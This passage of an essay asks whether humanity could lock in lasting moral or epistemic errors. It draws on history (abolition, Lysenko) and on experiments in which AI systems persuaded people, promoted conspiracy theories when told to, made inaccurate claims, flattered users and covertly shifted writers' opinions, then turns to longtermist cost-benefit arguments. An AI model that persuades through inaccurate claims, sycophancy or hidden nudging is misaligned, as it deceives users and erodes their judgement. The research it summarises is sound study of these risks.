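The divergence seems to have slowed. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Countries in the same region also became more alike. The 40 questions cover only some of what people value, and the period is far too short to reveal a trend that takes centuries.

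These results should reassure people who fear that all of humanity will settle into one mistake, because when one country goes wrong, people in others still disagree with it. They should discourage anyone who hopes that prosperity will lead people to the right values without much further effort. Disagreement helps only if people listen, and Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree most with one another tend to be furthest from the rest of the world. The countries with the most unusual values may therefore have the fewest critics at home and depend most on foreign critics they find easy to dismiss.

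### How slavery ended

Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and historians still argue about why it ended. In the 1940s the historian Eric Williams argued that changes in the British economy did more than conscience to end British slavery. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost every historian who followed him has had to ask whether slavery was doomed anyway and abolitionists only hastened its end. Nearly all scholars of abolitionism now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

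In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Christopher Brown, whose research MacAskill relies on, explains why a British campaign against the slave trade began only in the late 1780s. He thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath allowed a particular group of people to come together and take up the cause. If the war had gone differently, the group might not have formed when it did. 80,000 Hours reports that Brown accepts none of the usual arguments that people were bound to abolish slavery as they became richer and better educated, and that on his view a world where slavery was still widespread in 2023 isn't so far-fetched.

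Brown's account of how one campaign began is a good reason to think that Britain could have abolished slavery much later than it did. The evidence that slavery might have survived everywhere is thinner, because someone would also have to rule out the other ways it could have ended. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt that destroyed slavery there and led to the independence of Haiti in 1804, three years before Britain banned its slave trade. In the United States slavery ended after a civil war. Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation when it abolished slavery in the 1830s.

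Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for attributing the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. The critic complains that he treats slave revolts as important mainly because they helped or hindered that change. HistPhil notes that MacAskill does name enslaved rebels among the people who together ended slavery, so the disagreement is about how much weight the rebels deserve.

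If the critic is right, abolition was less lucky than MacAskill suggests, because it could have come about in several ways. But fewer of those ways involved deliberation. An army can free people without persuading their owners of anything, and a government can get owners to give in by paying them compensation. People may change their minds afterwards, when they no longer profit from the old belief. Recovery of this kind requires that the victims can fight, or that they have allies who can fight or pay on their behalf, and this might not be true of the victims of a future error.

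Abolition did not always last either. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. In the twentieth century, long after most governments had condemned slavery, the Nazi and Soviet regimes each forced millions of people to work in camps. Foreign armies ended the Nazi system, and Stalin's successors dismantled most of the Soviet one. The abolitionists' arguments did not prevent forced labour from returning in either country, which supports Dai's view that people can quickly lose moral progress they seemed to have made.

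### How genetics returned to the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union's suppression of genetics shows more clearly how death, argument and rivalry can work together. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist supported by Stalin, denied that genes carry heredity and claimed that farmers could change a crop's inherited traits by changing its growing conditions. In 1940 police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, a leading plant geneticist who had opposed Lysenko, and he died in prison three years later. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, laboratories closed, and the people best able to refute Lysenko's theory lost their jobs.

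Stalin died in March 1953, but Lysenko kept much of his power for another eleven years. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against him, and the following year he resigned as president of the agricultural academy. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, believed Lysenko's promises of better harvests and restored him to the post in 1961. Lysenko lost his power only after other party leaders removed Khrushchev in October 1964, largely for unrelated reasons. In 1965 he was removed from control of his institute, and investigators found that he had misrepresented the results from his experimental farm.

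The end of China's Cultural Revolution was much quicker. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested four of the movement's most prominent radical leaders. By the end of 1977 universities were again choosing students by competitive examination. Mao's death had such a rapid effect because his successors wanted to change course. A leader's death gives successors an opportunity to correct an error, but they still need a reason to do it. Although Khrushchev changed a great deal after Stalin died, he didn't want to change Soviet biology.

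Rivals helped give the Soviet Union a reason to correct Lysenko's errors. The government needed physicists to build nuclear weapons, so physicists could criticise Lysenko more safely than biologists could, and some of them sheltered geneticists in their own institutes. American farmers were growing high-yielding hybrid maize, which plant breeders had developed using the genetics that Lysenko rejected. Foreign biologists also continued their research, and in 1953 they worked out the structure of DNA. None of this removed Lysenko from office, but when he lost his protector, Soviet scientists could point to better results elsewhere and learn from colleagues who had never stopped studying genetics.

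By the narrowest count, the error lasted 17 years, and most of what ended it could be missing in a future where one power rules the world and its leaders don't age. There would be no American maize and no foreign laboratories, and the regime might have AI systems design its weapons instead of depending on physicists. People would still notice poor harvests, because a false theory of wheat eventually reduces the supply of bread. But a false theory about which beings can suffer might never cause a shortage, so its believers would have far less reason to look for a mistake.

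## How AI systems affect public reasoning today

Soviet biology recovered partly because some people could still recognise a bad experiment. Researchers have begun to measure whether conversations with AI systems strengthen or weaken this ability. Their experiments give some support both to Dai's fear of an adviser that is persuasive but wrong and to others' hope for one that talks people out of their errors. Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single conversation, and only a few followed people for months. A change of opinion that lasts a few weeks is not evidence of a permanent one. But the experiments can show whether AI systems move people towards the truth or just towards whatever view a system argues for, and whether people notice the difference.

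### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or a machine, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

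The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points and ordinary recruits by 4.7.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by about 7p, while the AI model raised it by 21p.

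The AI models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. These limits also cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

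Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This supports Dai's fear, because people can't correct an error they don't notice. But the participants had only a few minutes and little reason to check anything, whereas voters in a real campaign can also hear the other side's rebuttals.

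### What was left after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

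An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, found that about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking to 40 per cent of its size every month, only about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months, but the newer study found that about 15 per cent remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer, like the laws that Freitas-Groff studied.

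The small part of each opinion shift that lasts could matter if people talk to AI systems often. Suppose each conversation moves a woman's opinion by 13 points, and 11 of those points fade before the next one. If the other two never fade, 20 conversations will leave her 40 points from where she started. But if 85 per cent of her accumulated shift fades between conversations, she will never be more than about 15 points from her starting view. Nobody has tested which is closer to the truth, and Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors list repeated conversation as a question for future research. They also doubt that many people would discuss politics with an AI system for 14 minutes without being paid.

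### More persuasive and less accurate

The 2025 study tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. It checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly by machine, and rated 81 per cent accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it cut the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and that almost 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate instead of 16.

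The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A system that packs in as many claims as possible probably gets more of them wrong. So a developer could perhaps make a system more honest without making it less persuasive. But a developer who only wants to persuade has no reason to do so, because audiences don't penalise the errors.

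The study is also some evidence against the fear that one company with the biggest model will control public opinion. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. If many rivals can persuade this well, no single view is sure to win. However, according to the 2026 study, if everyone relies on a few companies' systems, those companies could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

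### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. The reduction was still there two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence would do little to change such beliefs, because people held them for emotional or social reasons.

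In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their experiment with 2,193 Americans. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI system argue against it. Average belief fell from about 80 points out of 100 to 70 in one study and 66 in another, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. The average participant still thought the theory was probably true, but in the second study about 23 per cent of those who began by leaning towards the theory ended up leaning against it. The researchers measured these changes straight after the conversation, so this replication doesn't show how long they last.

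The researchers also varied the conversation to find out why it worked. Telling people that the system would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. When the system was told to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single message tailored to the person's reasons achieved about 79 per cent of the full effect. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, which suggests that they were responding to the evidence and not just deferring to the system.

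A companion study used the same kind of conversation to spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and had AI systems argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. GPT-4o with its safeguards was almost as effective in both directions. People thought the system that misled them made better arguments and gave them more new information.

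The truth had some advantages over falsehood. About 16 per cent of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the system argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. A second conversation correcting the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

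Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet fewer than 6 per cent of the system's claims were now clearly false. Some of the remaining rise probably came from selectively chosen true facts, so a system can mislead people without lying to them.

The corrections worked because the researchers already knew that most of the theories were false and told the system to rebut the false ones. If almost everyone shared an error, including the people who built the AI systems, nobody would think to give that instruction. The experiments show that people can still respond to good evidence, but only when they are shown it.

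### Judging without help

Talking with an AI system can correct people's false beliefs without making them better at spotting misinformation on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21 per cent. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fakes.

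If heavy users of AI generally lose skill like this, society could end up with fewer mistaken beliefs but less ability to find the mistakes that remain. The study is too small to establish that they do. Participants judged only a few items alone in each session, and the researchers compared participants' scores with their earlier ones, so boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline.

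People may also check information less when they use chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who searched with a chatbot visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, but made equally good choices. Checking less saves effort when the chatbot is right, but gives people fewer chances to notice when it is wrong.

AI systems sometimes influence people without their knowing it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that such shifts often happen without the writer's awareness. A writer who accepts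 a suggested sentence may later remember the idea as her own, and so may not look for its weak points as she would in a debate.

### Systems that agree

Flattery can keep people from finding their mistakes even if everything the system tells them is true. Suppose a man is trying to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. He is 50 per cent confident that the rule is "even numbers", but it actually allows any whole number. He asks an AI assistant for five examples. Five random examples would have a 97 per cent chance of including an odd number, which would prove him wrong. The assistant instead gives him 4, 10, 16, 22 and 38 because they fit his idea. If he takes these for random examples, he should now be about 97 per cent confident, although he has learned nothing about the rule.

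*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically and tests it with a similar number game. People who played with an ordinary GPT model became about 5 points more confident in their guesses over three rounds. The effect is small, but the players had little reason to care about the answer. Flattery could have a much larger effect on beliefs people care about, such as their views of their marriage or their country.

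*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people considered a conflict with another person, either imagined or from their own lives, and an AI system either took their side or did not. Those whose side it took were less inclined to make amends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that, over time, agreeable systems also make dealing with other people seem like harder work. That could damage deliberation more than any single false belief, because friends and colleagues are often the ones who tell people they are wrong.

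### Fewer ideas to choose from

A society can recover from a mistake more easily if some of its members have different ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments, which suggest that AI assistance reduces this variety. In one, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had used AI-generated ideas, but the stories were more alike. In the other, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more similar ideas.

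The loss of variety depends on how people use the system. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied metaphors written by native and non-native speakers of English. When AI supplied the ideas, variety fell across the group, and the non-native speakers no longer contributed more of it than the native speakers. When people thought of their own ideas and used AI only to refine them, the group kept its variety. But writing metaphors is very different from moral reasoning, and people who write in a similar style may not hold similar beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how alike the models' own answers are, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence.

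Any narrowing could also feed on itself, through the loop between people and language models that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes. In the paper's mathematical model, people keep gathering their own evidence about some question and also consult an AI system. The system learns from their opinions, and they treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and then again in every later round. If N − 1 people use the system, λ₁ is the weight it gives each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight each person gives its answer, the group never settles on the truth when

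(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. The model shows how a group could stay wrong even while its members keep collecting good evidence, but it leaves out fact-checkers and anything the system learns from sources other than its users. According to the paper, people also tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so adding users wouldn't necessarily push a real society over the threshold.

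One simulation had a language model play 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics tested, the group ended up close to one extreme. Real people might be more stubborn, or might notice that the authority was repeating their own opinions.

A year of real users' conversations with ChatGPT models, about 838,000 in all, provides mixed evidence. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually through the model updates, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why variety dropped after the updates.

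### Machines as mediators

AI might help people correct one another by making productive disagreement easier. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write down their opinions, one language model drafts statements that might express what they share, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the best draft and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the system took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority.

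This experiment measured which statements people would endorse, and those statements may not be true. Slave traders could have found common ground too. Critics cited in the same paper object that deliberation should not aim at consensus at all. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) makes a more modest claim for the machine, describing common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. On this view, mediation can show a group where its members really disagree, which would help them find errors as long as nobody assumed the agreed statement was correct.

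Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate for them. This is almost the reverse of Christiano's plan, in which AI delegates handle the competition so that people are free to deliberate. A person whose representative does the arguing may get a fair compromise without hearing the objection that would have changed her mind.

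Other designs make people do more of the reasoning themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found hints that arguing for the other side with an AI system's help improves people's understanding of their opponents slowly but more durably. The sample was small, and the authors want to confirm the pattern in a larger one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested a chatbot that contradicts what people expect of political partisans. The authors followed participants for longer than the two weeks common in such research but still suspect that lasting change would take repeated conversations.

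### A study long enough to matter

To learn whether AI makes errors more permanent, researchers would need to measure how quickly people correct their mistakes. Suppose that 20 per cent of people who hold a false belief normally give it up each year, and that dependence on AI reduces this to 5 per cent. After a month, about 98 per cent of the first group and more than 99 per cent of the second would still hold it, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. After ten years, the figures would be 11 per cent and 60 per cent.

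A suitable study might follow 200 schools and workplaces for ten years. The researchers would randomly give some of them an assistant that simply answers questions, others an assistant that first asks for people's own reasoning and then shows them the best opposing evidence, and the rest ordinary web search. Assigning whole groups would be important because people pick up beliefs from those around them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a cheaper way to study individuals, using a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows them.

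Each year, participants would work without assistance on material containing planted errors, and the researchers would record how many errors the participants found and how long they took. Some questions should concern events that haven't happened yet, so that the study doesn't depend on the researchers' own beliefs being right. To study everyday use, the researchers could score sampled conversations on the scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which rates how far an AI system limits a user's ability to perceive the world accurately.

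After five years, the researchers would switch half of the groups to a different kind of assistant to see whether lost skills returned. They would also test newcomers who had never used the original one. If people recovered within a year or two, the damage would look like a temporary setback. If the errors survived the switch, spread to the newcomers and resisted open correction, the case for fearing derailment would be much stronger, though ten years couldn't prove that anything was permanent. The main practical difficulty is that developers replace their models every few months, so the researchers would have to keep each assistant's behaviour the same while its underlying model changed. By the tenth year, people outside the study might be using something very different.

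## How to weigh long-run errors against near-term harms

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cure 1,000 people of fatal diseases and give each another 50 years, a total of 50,000 years of life. The second would slightly reduce the damage from a lasting error in human deliberation, and most of the beneficiaries would be born long after the foundation had closed. To compare the two, the foundation needs to estimate the second benefit in years of life as well.

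### A formula for the comparison

Let f be the share of value lost, taken here as the fraction of each year's value that people lose while the error lasts. Let P be the number of people alive each year, and s the chance in any year that people undo the error, so that it lasts about 1/s years on average. Finally, let r be the fraction of the total loss that the programme prevents. Then

gain = r × f × P / s

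If the population is 10 billion and f is 0.2, Christiano's rough estimate of the share of value that bad deliberation will destroy, the error destroys as much value each year as 2 billion years of life. If s, the yearly chance of undoing the error, is 1 per cent, the error lasts a century on average and destroys the equivalent of 200 billion years of life. The second programme then does as much good as the first if it prevents 2.5 ten-millionths of that loss. In general, the two programmes do equal good when r is 0.000025 × s. If s is one in a million, the error lasts a million years on average, and the second programme has to prevent 2.5 parts in 100 billion of the loss.

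Raising f to 0.5, closer to Dai's estimate, lowers the required r by a factor of only 2.5. Lowering s from 1 per cent to one in a million lowers the required r by a factor of 10,000, and guesses about what a programme can achieve differ just as widely. So the disagreement between Dai and Christiano matters far less here than how long an error would last and whether anyone can prevent it.

The example takes its values of f from Dai's and Christiano's estimates of a slightly different quantity, the expected share of the whole future's value that people will lose. Those estimates already allow for the chance that people recover, so an error that ended after a century would count as almost no loss. Part of their disagreement about f is therefore about s, because Christiano seems to expect nearly everyone to drop bad ideas eventually and Dai doesn't. Neither gave separate figures for how bad each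 year would be and how long the error would last.

### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a similar comparison in *The case for strong longtermism* for the most important decisions people now face, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. They argue that in these decisions every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now.

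Their benchmark is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To estimate what $100 might do for the far future, they need the expected number of future people. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because even a small chance that humanity settles other planets greatly raises the average. They repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ people, and with 10¹⁴, which is 10 billion people a century for a million years. The table gives the number of lives they expect $100 to save or add to the future.

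| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only work on AI saves more lives than bednets. The AI risks include a permanent dictatorship enforced by AI, which could amount to derailment. But the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and they judge that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. If both figures were 0.001 per cent and only 10¹⁴ people were to come, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer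 than if it were spent on bednets. They think such pessimism is unreasonable, but acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

At their price of $4,000 a life, the foundation would need about $4 million to save 1,000 people. If the error would last a century, the same money would have to prevent one four-millionth of the loss to do as much good. At that rate, preventing all of it would cost $16 trillion, so the second programme is the better buy if people could prevent the whole error for less. If the error would last a million years, the limit rises to $160 quadrillion, more than the world economy would produce in a thousand years at its present size. A sceptic of the second programme who accepts that the error would last that long has to believe that almost no amount of money could prevent it. This isn't absurd, since nobody knows how to produce a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, however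 much they spend.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on any existing project working. If none does, a society can fund research to find a better one, or invest the money until somebody finds it. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that nothing people can do now, including looking for better options, would noticeably improve the far future. Saving protects less well against derailment than against asteroids, though, because the fund's trustees in 2200 may share the mistaken values it was supposed to prevent.

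The argument does depend on counting a year of life in the far future as fully as a year today. If the foundation instead valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before, it would divide by s + 0.01 instead of s. An error expected to last a million years would then count for no more than an error lasting a century does without the discount. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount, and that 38 per cent of economists in one survey also rejected it.

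People may also deny that they ought to do whatever does the most good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and doing so wouldn't violate anyone's rights or require a great sacrifice. Karri Heikkinen disputes this on behalf of moral views on which many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one large one. On such a view, slightly improving the prospects of a trillion people might never justify letting one child die. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have a duty to vote or to cut their carbon emissions, although no single person gains much from it. Heikkinen doesn't think they have shown the opposing views to be mistaken, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

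### Events that cancel the difference

Preventing an error achieves less if people later make the same error anyway. Suppose reformers stop a world government from locking in a false creed in 2100, and another government locks in the same creed in 2200. The reformers have gained humanity one century, however long the creed then lasts.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by counting every "nullifying event", anything after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. In his simpler model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, and the expected gain has the same form as r × f × P / s. But s now includes the chance that the rescued society goes wrong later, as well as the chance that a derailed one recovers. If a rescued society faces a 1 per cent chance of a new derailment every century, s can't fall below about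 one in 10,000, even if derailed societies never recover. Preventing one error is therefore worth much more if the same effort makes later errors less likely.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health, which he expects to add 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked only on preventing extinction for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by just one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion.

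On these figures, preventing extinction does more good only if nullifying events happen less often than about 1.2 times every 100 million years. If humanity spreads to other stars, the number of people who benefit keeps growing, and the threshold rises to about once in 7,400 years. Both thresholds depend on his pessimistic assumption about how much $1 million can achieve. One estimate he cites implies that it would be about five million times as effective as he assumes.

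The same pessimism would make it very hard to justify spending on preventing derailment. If $4 million prevented only 8 parts in 100 trillion of the loss, the error would have to last about 310 million years for the foundation's second programme to match its first.

Uncertainty about s tends to favour the long-run programme. Suppose the foundation thinks s is almost certainly 1 per cent, but gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is one in a million. The gain depends on how long the error lasts, and the average duration is about 1,100 years, because the unlikely case alone adds 1,000 years. Calculating the duration from the average value of s, which is still about 1 per cent, would give only a century. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the longtermist case much more robust, but also more dependent on small chances of enormous benefits.

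Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some choices fade, or "wash out", as Thorstad describes. But they argue that the world may soon settle into one of several states that would each last an extremely long time, such as extinction or rule by an AI system whose goals never change. An action that makes a better state more likely would then have a lasting effect. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

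Washing out may be a bigger problem for work on extinction than for work on derailment. If a replacement civilisation would probably arise, as MacAskill expects, and would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than people assume. But a derailed civilisation that defended its territory would prevent a replacement from arising.

### How many choices qualify

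Besides pointing out that effects can fade quickly, Thorstad argues that "swamping" options are rare. These are actions whose expected long-run benefits exceed anything that other options could achieve in the short run, so they would clearly support strong longtermism. Riley Harris's *Summary* explains that people may be unable to predict lasting effects and may struggle to recognise the best long-run options even when they have them.

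Thorstad adds that strong longtermism often fails within a single area of work. A health minister choosing between tuberculosis clinics and diabetes clinics may have no option whose long-run benefits exceed the short-run ones.

Greaves and MacAskill can accept much of this, because their argument needs only one good long-run option, and a donor who can give to anything has many options to choose from. Thorstad has described the scope of longtermism as restricted, "if perhaps nonempty", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But if good long-run options are rare, people who want to protect deliberation can't assume that they have found one. Someone who proposes to teach logic in schools, for example, has to explain why the lessons would still matter in 10,000 years, whereas an astronomer can explain how a telescope finds asteroids and why deflecting one could save humanity.

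People may also overlook their best option. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who could perhaps have done most for the future by hastening the scientific revolution. He would probably never have thought of this, and might have supported spreading Christianity by violence instead. They reply that people can only choose sensibly among options they know about, and that overlooking a better option doesn't make the others worse. So the medieval longtermist wasn't irrational, but he would still have done harm while expecting to do good.

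### When nobody knows the sign

Philosophers call someone clueless about an action if she can't tell whether its long-run effects are likely to be good or bad overall. In the formula, she doesn't know whether r is positive or negative.

Everyday choices cause little difficulty, since Greaves and MacAskill treat the unknown effects of such choices as cancelling out. Someone deciding whether to help a stranger across the road, for example, has no reason to expect better distant results from either option. Deliberate attempts to shape the future are harder to judge, because people often have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects.

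The main plans for protecting deliberation could all end up damaging it. Christiano's proposal to shield deliberation from competition could make people reason worse if Dai is right that competition helps sustain epistemic norms, and Ord's long reflection could become the lock-in that Hanson fears.

Suppose a project has a 50.1 per cent chance of preventing a millionth of the loss and a 49.9 per cent chance of adding a millionth to it. On average it prevents 2 parts in a billion of the loss. If the error would last a million years, that is 80 times what the foundation needs. But if the chances are reversed, the project does as much harm on average. The foundation would have to judge the odds to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody can judge a social reform that precisely.

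Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view seems right for a narrow technical aim, such as finding faults in a system before its release. It is less convincing for an attempt to change how a whole civilisation thinks.

When evidence is this weak, some philosophers use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The foundation might give its project a 48 to 53 per cent chance of helping, and call it better than the cures only if it comes out ahead throughout that range. The project would then be neither better nor worse than the cures. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include figures low enough for bednets to beat AI safety, but they are less sure of this than when each person must settle on one probability.

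Cluelessness doesn't automatically favour near-term work. The 1,000 people whom the first programme saves will have children, vote and start businesses, and nobody knows how this will affect the far future either. Greaves and MacAskill leave such effects out of their bednet figure. If the unknown effects of the cures cancel out, the 50,000 years of life remain. If they don't, the foundation is clueless about both programmes. It might reasonably choose the cures because it at least knows that 1,000 people would live.

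Some people may prefer bednets just because the odds are better known. Many people who could win a prize by drawing a red ball would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care about how uncertain the world's future is, which can differ from how uncertain her own contribution is. Suppose a woman will win $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn. If she adds a bet that pays $100 if the same draw is black, she is certain to win. Pandemic preparations might similarly make the future less uncertain, even if nobody can say how much good they will do.

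### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving a million trillion lives. The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think it is permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires people to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

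But it is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed with a sequence of gambles. Suppose someone can save 1,000 people for certain, but can swap this for a gamble that is 1 per cent less likely to succeed and would save ten times as many. She would probably accept. After about 2,750 similar swaps, her chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If she accepts every swap and her preferences are consistent, she has to prefer the last gamble to saving 1,000 people for certain. To avoid this, she has to refuse a swap somewhere, giving up the chance to save ten times as many people because it is 1 per cent less likely to succeed.

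Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances may not be so tiny for society as a whole. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it's fanatical to wear a helmet. On their figures, $1 billion could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. But a $10,000 donation would reduce it by only one in 10 billion, and they concede that people rarely act on such odds in everyday life. If 10,000 people each gave that much, they would reduce the risk by one in a million, but each person controls only their own donation.

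A programme with a small r might have a one in a billion chance of preventing the whole error, or it might be certain to prevent a billionth of it. Someone who distrusts long shots could still support a programme that is certain to have a small effect. They could also check whether their conclusion depends on an unlikely value of s. If the foundation ignored its 1 in 1,000 chance of a million-year error, the expected duration would fall from 1,100 years to a century, and the second programme would have to be 11 times as effective to match the first. Any rule about which chances to ignore would be somewhat arbitrary, but the foundation would at least know which chances its decision depended on.

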